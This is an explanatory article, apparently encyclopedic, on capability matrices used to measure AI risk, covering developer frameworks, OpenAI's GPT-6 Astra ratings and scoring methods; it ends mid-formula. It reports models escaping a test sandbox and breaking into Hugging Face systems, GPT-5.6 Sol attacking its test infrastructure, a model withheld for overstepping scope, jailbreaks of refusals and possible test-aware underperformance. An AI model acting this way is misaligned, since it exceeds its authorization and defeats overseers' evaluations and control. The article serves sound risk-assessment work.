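# Capability matrices for AI systems and their use in measuring risk

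## What a capability matrix records

A capability matrix is a table of what AI systems can do. One side lists capabilities, the other lists systems, levels or threats, and each cell holds a value that someone has measured or judged. "Capability" here means what a system can do when testers draw out its full ability, whether or not it normally uses that ability. Developers, outside evaluators and governments use these tables to judge which harms a system could cause or help people cause.

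The term "capability matrix" has no agreed definition, and most of the tables that fit it have other names, so a table's name is a poor guide to what its rows, columns and cells hold. The OECD publishes "AI Capability Indicators". *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents "ability profiles". The table in the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is called an "indicator", and OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has "Tracked Categories".

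The hypothetical matrix below shows scores for three systems on four capabilities, from 0 (no useful ability) to 5 (success on tasks that challenge human experts).

| Capability | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Planning over many steps | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Troubleshooting biology experiments | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Persuading people in conversation | 3 | 4 | 2 |

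Each column is one system's capability profile. B scores at least as high as A on every row, so it is safe to call B more capable. B and C can't be ranked this way, because C plans better while B is better at biology and persuasion. B's average is 3.25 and C's is 2.75, but someone worried about a system breaking into a company network unattended should probably worry more about C, which can both find the flaws and plan the operation. The main reason for keeping a table instead of a single number is that an average discards information about which capabilities a system combines.

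A cell describes a general ability, which doesn't guarantee success on the next attempt. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) draws this distinction with the example of a baseball player. The generic claim "Jian can hit a home run" can be true even though "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is false.

### Scores, abilities and threats

Three different tables go by the name, and confusing them causes a good deal of trouble.

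A score table records how well each system did on each test. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, averaged 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. That figure is a poor guide to whether the model will solve a particular AIME problem, even a very easy one, or to how it will do on other mathematics tests, because a score depends on the test as well as on the system. Suppose a system gets simple additions right 95% of the time. If an exercise combines ten of them and is marked correct only when all ten are right, the system will pass about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), although the additions are no harder. Multiple-choice questions can raise scores, since blind guessing among four options earns 25%.

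An ability table records systems' abilities, which are inferred, usually from many scores. People use it to predict what a system can do, including on tasks it has not yet been given. Zhou and colleagues grade both tasks and systems on the same scales. In their example, a system has the profile (1, 2, 4, 2) on four abilities and a task demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The table predicts that the system will fail and, unlike a score table, shows why: the task needs level 4 on the second ability, and the system has level 2.

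Experts can also fill in an ability table using their own judgment, without inferring abilities from tests. The OECD asked a group of experts to rate the most advanced AI in nine domains on scales from 1 to 5. As of November 2024, they gave language a 3 and problem solving a 2. AI has advanced a lot since then, so the table's form is now more useful than its ratings. To earn a level, a system must show most of what the level describes, consistently and reliably. "Most" is open to interpretation, and the experts put language models on the border between 2 and 3 before settling on 3. Ratings from different schemes also aren't interchangeable. A 5 on an OECD scale is the maximum and means that AI replicates every aspect of the human ability, whereas Zhou and colleagues set no upper limit on their scales so that they can keep measuring progress.

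Some published test results come closer than plain scores to describing a model's ability, because the tasks are graded by difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts cyber tasks by how much experience a human would need to do them. Models went from apprentice-level tasks (under a year of experience) in 2023 to their first expert-level ones (typically ten years or more) in 2025.

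A threat table lists capabilities against the harms each would make possible if some system had it, so it need not include any actual system. *Capability Risks*, from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, is one example. It pairs reasoning and problem solving with the risk that a system becomes unsafe "due to overthinking". A forum post, *A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities*, makes the more ambitious proposal of taking a list of 15 to 50 cognitive capabilities and a catalogue of risks, then working out which combinations of capabilities could enable which risks. Its author spent 30 to 60 minutes on it and asks for criticism, so it is best read as a sketch of a full threat table.

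A risk assessment needs both an ability table and something like a threat table. The threat table is needed to draw conclusions about harm from the abilities measured, but it doesn't show whether any existing system has the abilities it lists. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by a company that tests the security risks of AI models, treats the two as separate branches of work, one measuring what a system can do and the other establishing what level of ability becomes worrying in a specific scenario.

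Published tables don't always keep to one type. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a table with models along the top and risk domains down the side. It looks like an ability table, but its cells describe which tests each developer ran. A full cell is therefore evidence that the developer tested diligently, not that the model is dangerous.

### Where the values come from

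A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. An evaluation is the broader process of testing a system for some property and drawing a conclusion. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) compares a benchmark to a single measuring tool and an evaluation to a complete protocol that may use several tools and starts from what could go wrong instead of what is easy to measure. Usage varies, though, and *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses "evaluation" only for the structured test, not for the analysis that follows.

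In most serious tests, the model runs inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools and memory and limits its time or computation. Grey and Segerie's nearest word for this is "scaffolding". They describe one harness, from the testing organisation METR, that works in a loop. One component writes a prompt, a second has the model produce several candidate answers, a third picks the most promising, and a fourth carries it out and observes the result, which feeds into the next prompt. The same model may do much better in such a loop than when it has to answer once.

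Building a good harness is part of elicitation, which means drawing out a system's full ability by prompting, tooling or further training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among developers' commitments and describes it as testing that does not underestimate what the model can do. Full elicitation matters because a cell in a capability matrix is a claim about the most a system can do, and readers cannot tell from the number alone whether the test was careful.

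### What belongs to the system and what surrounds it

When an ability table gives System B a 4 for finding flaws in software, the 4 describes B's internal ability, regardless of what B is connected to. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a paper by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, distinguishes absolute capabilities from contextual ones. An affordance is an outside tool, permission or connection that lets a system act on the world, such as internet access. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do under any set of affordances, and its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. If a system knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection, browsing is one of its absolute capabilities but not a contextual one. Connecting it makes browsing a contextual capability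 too, without changing its absolute capabilities. An entry in an ability table should record the absolute capability.

The internal value includes skill at using tools. The definition covers any affordances the system might have, so skill with a debugger counts as the system's own capability even though the debugger is not part of the system. PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* makes the same distinction, listing tool use under capabilities and access to tools under affordances. Evaluators who want the internal value should therefore test with tools switched on. Grey and Segerie distinguish minimal, typical and maximal affordances during testing, and the maximal condition shows the full extent of what a system can accomplish.

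The internal value also leaves out propensity, which is what a system tends to do by default. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, usually declined requests for harmful content politely, but it produced the content when users found the right "jailbreak" prompt. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, the model tended to refuse even though it was still capable of producing the content. A matrix that scored those refusals as inability would understate the model's capability.

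Safeguards are measures that a developer or operator adds to stop an ability from causing harm, such as prompt filters, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. Sharkey and colleagues count guardrails among the limits on affordances, which is reasonable, since a filter does restrict how a model can affect the world. Separating safeguards from affordances is still useful, because a safeguard can fail under attack and an assessor will want to know what the model could do if that happened. Training a model to refuse is hard to classify because developers treat it as a safeguard, but it works by changing a propensity.

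A matrix should state what it counts as the system, because the boundary is unclear and no convention settles it. Sharkey and colleagues include the model's weights, its standing instructions (the system prompt) and any databases it retrieves from. Under this definition, if a model with no skill at cyberattacks is given the documentation for attack software in its system prompt, the resulting system may have the skill, and the value in the cell changes without any retraining. They also list scaffolding twice, as one of the system's parameters and as one of the things that determine its affordances.

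Affordances also don't always stay as the operator set them. Sharkey and colleagues have a third category, reachable capabilities, which covers what a system could do with affordances it might acquire for itself. For example, a model that can't add two six-digit numbers could browse to an online calculator. A more serious case emerged in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, gained internet access and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts the incident. Capability and affordance are still different concepts, but a strong enough system can use its capabilities to gain more affordances.

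### Why capability is evidence about risk

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual definition of risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. For a single scenario, analysts can multiply the two to get the expected harm.

System B's cell in the matrix has the same 4 for finding flaws in software in two settings with very different risks. In the first, B runs on a machine with no network connection, and a bank's security staff give it the bank's own code and read its reports. In the second, B sits behind a public website, and anonymous users can have it run commands and reach the open internet. If a successful break-in costs $10 million in either setting, and the yearly chance of one to which B contributes is 1 in 10,000 in the first and 1 in 100 in the second, the expected harm is $1,000 a year in the first and $100,000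 in the second. In this made-up example, the hundredfold difference comes entirely from the affordances and the users.

A capability matrix records capabilities, rather than risk itself, partly because capabilities are easier to evaluate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes this case, and describes capability as a key risk factor and "an imperfect proxy for risk". A system that cannot perform a step in an attack cannot supply that step to an attacker, so a low entry, if correct, limits what the system can contribute. A high entry is weaker evidence, because the capability removes one obstacle and there may be several others. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI reflects this. According to CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, the code requires providers to consider propensities and affordances, as well as capabilities, as sources of risk.

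A threat model identifies the other obstacles by describing who could cause a given harm, by what steps, and what each step requires. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes threat modelling as a systematic way to anticipate how various actors might use frontier AI to cause harm and to map their routes to it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds an assessment of the "affordances" that misuse of the AI would offer a threat actor. (There the word refers to what the AI gives the person, the reverse of its meaning above.) Without a threat model, test results support only modest conclusions. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) could not rule out that most of the models it tested fell into a "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk, and it says that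 any further claim would need detailed threat modelling.

Uplift is how much a system raises an actor's chance of success over the actor's chance without it, and it depends largely on who the actor is. CSIS observes that a model can explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material. The explanation is close to worthless to a novice, but it might be of real help to a state that already has the centrifuges.

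Uplift can be large at one step and undetectable over the whole process. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds differ from probabilities, so if one person in ten succeeded with the internet alone, about one in three would succeed with the model. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on completing a sequence of several practical steps. A trial of that size could have missed a modest effect, and newer models may do better. Even so, readers of a matrix with an accurate, high value for protocol writing could not have inferred the laboratory result from it, because laboratory work also depends on materials and practical skill.

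## How developers choose what to list and report it

Developers usually build a capability matrix by starting with the harms they most want to prevent, rather than by listing everything their models can do. They identify the abilities that would make those harms possible and decide how much of each ability would be worrying. Then they choose tests and report a classification. OpenAI's records from 2026 show the whole process, including where it depends on judgment.

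### From harms to rows

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for testing and releasing its most advanced models, tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. A harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The three categories that meet these conditions are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). The severity condition excludes smaller harms, but OpenAI deals with those elsewhere in its safety work. The measurability condition is more troubling because it can exclude a very serious harm that nobody has a good test for.

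Developers then work out which capabilities a model would need to cause harm. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause harm through them, according to the policy extracts that METR collected in December 2025. Meta starts from outcomes, one of which is the spread of known biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In a scenario under that outcome, small groups of such people reliably carry out complex laboratory protocols, which largely determines what an evaluator needs to test.

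This step depends on expert opinion about where attackers get stuck. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety record published with its flagship model, hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge gained by doing the work. OpenAI therefore tests troubleshooting. If novices mostly fail for another reason, such as being unable to get materials, high troubleshooting scores would be a much weaker measure of the threat.

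Developers also disagree about which rows to include. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common threats in the twelve company policies that METR compared, but only six list AI research. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA include manipulation, which is not among OpenAI's three categories, and Cohere includes child sexual exploitation and insecure code. A capability may therefore be missing from a company's table because the company decided not to track it.

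### Setting the levels

OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical. High means a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and those at Critical also need them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release them.

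Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for each of its categories. Anthropic previously used the levels CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It now uses CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons, along with a test of whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the speed of AI research. The table below compares the three companies. The cyber wording for OpenAI comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*.

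| Category | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (framework version 3.0) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | **High:** meaningful help for a novice creating a known threat. **Critical:** helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a threat without human intervention | **Uplift level 1:** help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale (the category also covers nuclear and radiological weapons) | **CB-1:** known weapons. **CB-2:** novel weapons |
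| Cyberattacks | **High:** removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating them against reasonably hardened targets. **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Has its own category | A category in its earlier policy (version 2.2) |
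| AI research | **High:** as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. **Critical:** a still higher level | Has its own category | A sustained 2x speed-up |

The levels in a row aren't equivalent. OpenAI's High level for biology is based on how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, and DeepMind's is based on harm beyond a baseline without generative AI. Both baselines are fixed, so a model can't be rated lower just because rival models already offer the same help. DeepMind's level also mentions expected harm, so it is closer to a limit on risk than to a pure capability threshold.

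Some definitions don't separate capability from propensity. Microsoft grades models from low to critical, and rates a model low for weapons of mass destruction if it either doesn't respond to relevant queries or gives only public information. Under this definition, a highly capable model that refuses could get the same grade as a model that lacks the capability.

### Three kinds of assessment

Frontier Model Forum describes three common ways to find out whether a model has reached a threshold.

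A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already assessed. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks than a model judged safe to release without safeguards, the developer can reasonably conclude that the new model is also safe to release without them. If the two perform about the same and the older model was safe only because of its safeguards, the new one needs those safeguards as well. This method takes few resources, and developers can use ordinary benchmarks for it, including general tests of science knowledge. However, any mistake in the original judgment carries over to the new one. The method also works badly when a model gains a new kind of ability, such as using a computer, that the old benchmarks don't cover.

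A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific ability whose absence, according to experts, currently prevents a harm. If novices can't make a weapon because they lack laboratory skills, evaluators test whether the model can guide them through laboratory protocols. Poor performance by the model is reassuring only if the experts identified the right bottleneck.

Threat simulation avoids much of that dependence by having people attempt a large part of the scenario. Evaluators might ask novices to carry out a harmless version of the core steps, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates. This estimates uplift more directly, but it takes people and time, and the trial must be large enough to detect an effect.

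The Forum suggests a natural order for the methods. A model well behind the frontier may need only the relative comparison. If that isn't enough to clear the model, the developer looks for remaining bottlenecks, and if it can't identify any, a threat simulation becomes more useful. In practice, developers often mix the methods or run them at the same time. OpenAI's Astra record is mostly a bottleneck assessment for biology, while its most important cyber tests are closer to attack simulations.

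### GPT-6 Astra: the cyber entry

OpenAI first gave Astra a provisional cyber rating. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out the Critical level, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported, but it stressed that it had not yet classified the model as Critical. It tightened security anyway and paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. By 1 September the company had enough evidence to designate Astra Critical, which it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was the first model to receive that designation from OpenAI in any category.

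The benchmark scores were high but not decisive. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) into a working attack. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because Astra's training data might have included old vulnerabilities. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different published flaw instead.

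OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

The evidence closest to the definition of Critical came from long trials on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools. They supervised only for safety and validation, and were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the work. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser's protections. The experts then realised that the build it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, and it succeeded against the public release after another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra found new flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to gain full control from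 an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

In outside tests by Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Whether these results fit the Critical definition depends on what "many" and "hardened" mean. A browser and an operating system are very important targets, but two is not obviously "many". However, Astra attacked them with little human help, and Irregular's tests also found flaws in mobile phones and cloud databases. OpenAI based its conclusion on the evidence as a whole. That conclusion seems reasonable given the danger of rating such a model too low, but another assessor could accept every result and still disagree about the level.

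### GPT-6 Astra: the biology and self-improvement entries

The biology entry is High as a precaution. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory knowledge and compared the scores with "indicative thresholds", which it based on how well experts did.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
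| Troubleshooting published protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra refuses some biology questions, so for the last column OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get an upper bound. This makes the biggest difference on the tacit knowledge test, which Astra passes only after the adjustment. The extra 26.67 percentage points come from 16 of the 60 questions, and nobody knows how many of those Astra would have answered correctly.

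Three of the four adjusted scores are above their thresholds, although OpenAI thinks two of the three tests may be saturated, meaning they no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. The company treats Astra as High based on this evidence, but says laboratory studies of uplift could eventually change that conclusion. So the entry means the evidence was strong enough to require safeguards, not that OpenAI has shown that novices can make weapons with Astra's help.

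For the Critical level, OpenAI used four biological design tests, which measure how well Astra predicts the behaviour of proteins and viruses. Some used a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which OpenAI had not given the usual training to refuse requests. Astra was below the threshold on all four tests. It scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 when predicting how well modified virus shells would package their contents. OpenAI describes several of these thresholds as difficult to set and preliminary, and it consulted 14 outside experts on three of them.

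SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra separately. Astra got the highest score SecureBio had recorded so far on a virology troubleshooting test, but it did about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on another biology test and worse on a third.

The self-improvement entry is below High. OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or about 32 of the 41. This was clearly better than its predecessor's score but below the indicative threshold for High. Astra also beat its predecessor at speeding up the training of a small language model, though OpenAI points out that this doesn't show that Astra can run training at the largest scale.

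### The record two months later

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, dated 17 November 2026, soon followed the Astra card. These two cards and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* together form a small capability matrix of the company's models.

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | High | Below High |
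| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |

GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first publicly released model at the High level in self-improvement. Sol, the lighter of the two new models, is now at the Critical level in cyber as well, which only the company's largest model had reached before.

The cyber column also gives the same entry to three models that performed differently on a test with recently disclosed browser vulnerabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing on the target in 53.5% of attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5% and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The two GPT-6.2 models still failed at Irregular's 15 hardest challenges and did not break into any fully protected target.

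The biology column didn't change, and the underlying test scores changed little. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reports slightly lower scores on the tests for a High rating and small gains on those for Critical. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he isn't sure, partly because he worries that models may underperform when they recognise a test.

Scores from different cards may not be directly comparable, so each score should appear with its date and card version. OpenAI changed how it scored ExploitBench between the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 cards, which raised results slightly. It also revised the Astra card several times in September, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test.

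The matrix also doesn't show why one model is missing from it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of how it behaved, including problems with "staying within scope and authorization". Those are propensities, so even an accurate table of capabilities could not have explained the decision.

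### Assessment before internal use

Developers often use a model internally long before they release it. If they assess it only at release, they may miss the period when it has access to valuable internal systems and its safeguards are unfinished. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so an assessment at public launch would have come too late.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing actions that its developer doesn't want) before large-scale internal use of a model that is at High in cyber. At Critical, the requirements start during development. For Astra, OpenAI added encryption for the model's files and monitoring that can alert staff to stop a task. It also required the model to pass an alignment evaluation and then go through a period of restricted use before making it more widely available to employees as a coding agent.

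Much of this happened while the cyber entry was still provisional. That is probably the best argument for precautionary entries, since without one the company would have been running a model with Critical capabilities under weaker controls while it gathered proof.

Tests of propensity also matter. OpenAI gave models very hard cyber tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra was the more capable attacker, so a company deciding which model to deploy on its own network would need both the capability and propensity results. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards into stages for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with alignment tests and close monitoring at the internal stage.

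### Outside tests and comparisons

OpenAI rates its own models, but Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 study tested models from several developers across seven risk areas and placed them in coloured zones. Green means that routine deployment with monitoring is acceptable, yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red means suspending development or deployment. No model was in the red zone. All were green for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research, while most were yellow for persuasion.

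The results are too old to describe current models, but the format is still useful because one evaluator ran the same tests on every model. The colours combine a finding about the model with a recommendation about what to do, so a reader who disagrees with the recommendation has to consult the underlying scores.

Outside reviewers have found large gaps in what companies record. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale harms such as biological or cyber terrorism. One of its reviewers complained that companies usually don't explain how a given test relates to a given risk. OpenAI's biology entry for Astra explains this better than many, since the card identifies the supposed bottleneck and the test for it.

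Two comparisons of the policies from December 2025 measured different things, so both can be right even though one is much more critical. METR counted whether a policy contained a given element, and found capability thresholds in nine of twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed how well twelve companies had specified such elements. It scored their frameworks between 8% and 35%, and criticised them for rarely specifying quantitative limits on risk or the capability thresholds at which development would pause. METR would count a promise to halt "if safeguards are inadequate", but an outsider could not easily tell from it when the company would have to stop.

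### What the law requires

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must define tiers for each systemic risk they identify. According to METR's extract of the relevant measure, signatories must define the tiers in terms of model capabilities, though they may add propensities or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before placing it on the market, and run lighter evaluations at set points during development.

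OpenAI has signed the Code, but its public cyber scale ends at Critical, which Astra has already reached. Read literally, the Code's requirement for an unreached tier would require OpenAI to define a higher one. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company is already rewriting its framework because its models are approaching or crossing the old thresholds. A higher tier would also help readers of the matrix, since the current scale cannot show a cyber capability beyond Critical.

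California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers choose the thresholds themselves. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release a new model.

SB 53 also covers internal use. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public may therefore see no entry for a model that a company uses only internally, even when the state has received a summary of the risks.

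New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report serious safety incidents. Neither state law prescribes a common set of rows or levels, so two companies can comply and still publish tables that readers can't compare cell by cell.

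## How a test result becomes a capability level

OpenAI decided Astra's cyber level by weighing several kinds of evidence. Evaluators can also use a fixed rule, which is easier for outsiders to check. Irregular has published such a rule, which combines many test results on one capability into a single level.

### From success rates to a level

Irregular's method starts with tasks sorted by difficulty, including several different ones at each difficulty. Each task should have clear capability requirements, run under controlled and reproducible conditions, and give a result that is easy to score. AI systems are inconsistent, so evaluators run every task several times. They plot the percentage of successful attempts at each difficulty as a curve, which usually starts near 100%, drops through a middle range and ends near zero. To get the capability level, they find the difficulty at which the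 curve crosses a success rate they picked in advance, such as 10%.

Suppose two systems get the following (invented) success rates at finding flaws in software.

| Difficulty | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 95% |
| 4 | 20% | 12% |
| 5 | 4% | 0% |

D's curve crosses 10% between difficulties 4 and 5. A straight line between those two points puts D's level at about 4.6, or 4 if the matrix uses only whole numbers. With a cut-off of 50%, the same results give a level of 3.25, or 3 in whole numbers.

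The choice of cut-off can reverse a ranking. E's level is about 4.2 at the 10% cut-off and 3.5 at the 50% cut-off, so D ranks above E at one cut-off and below it at the other.

The appropriate cut-off depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An attacker who can easily try again needs only an occasional success. If D has a 20% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A cut-off of 10% is sensible for that kind of threat. If the first failure would set off an alarm, a cut-off of 50% or 80% is more informative. In either case, evaluators should fix the cut-off before they see the results, so that they can't pick one that gives the level they want.

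The same problem applies to METR's time horizons, which measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest on record at the time. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models', according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A matrix could therefore show either a record or no progress, depending on which success rate it uses as the cut-off.

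### What one number leaves out

Irregular admits that its method discards information, but argues that people making decisions often need one number. The lost information includes the slope of the curve. E is nearly perfect up to difficulty 3 and then collapses, while D declines gradually, but their levels don't show this.

The success rates also don't show how successes are spread across tasks. D's 20% at difficulty 4 could mean that it solves each task one time in five, or that it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest. In the second case, an attacker gains nothing by retrying. The 89% figure above holds only if D has a one-in-five chance on the task being attempted. Evaluators can show which case applies by publishing results for each task.

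A system can also improve a great deal without changing level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on how the company's researchers use AI agents, estimates how often the agents complete research tasks without help.

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

All four rates lie between 10% and 50%. A matrix built from these two bands would show no change between March and October under either cut-off, even though the success rate doubled in one band and nearly tripled in the other.

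The averages also cover different kinds of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code to run finished models. Someone worried about AI taking over AI research would learn more from a separate row for each kind of work than from one level for "research".

### When the tasks run out

The method needs tasks hard enough for the curve to fall below the cut-off. If a system succeeds every time at all five difficulties, the evaluator should enter "above 5", because "5" would understate the system's capability by an unknown amount.

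This has already happened in cyber testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates 80% time horizons from a set of cyber tasks. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, completed all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. Both models had a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. (A token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes.) Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

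Levels near the top of the scale also depend more on how analysts fit the curve. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its statistical model cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. Adding hard tasks helps. In January, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which made its estimates for recent models noticeably more precise.

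Longer tasks aren't always enough, because some important work is hard to score. In November METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update included more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Choosing tasks that are easy to score tends to leave out work like this, so a high level on automatically checked tasks is weak evidence about work that depends on judgment.

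### How much ten attempts can show

Evaluators estimate a system's true success rate from a limited number of attempts, and for long tasks the number is often very small.

AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which finished it in 6 of 10.

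The success rate doubled, but both figures are very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For a small number of attempts, statisticians often use the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

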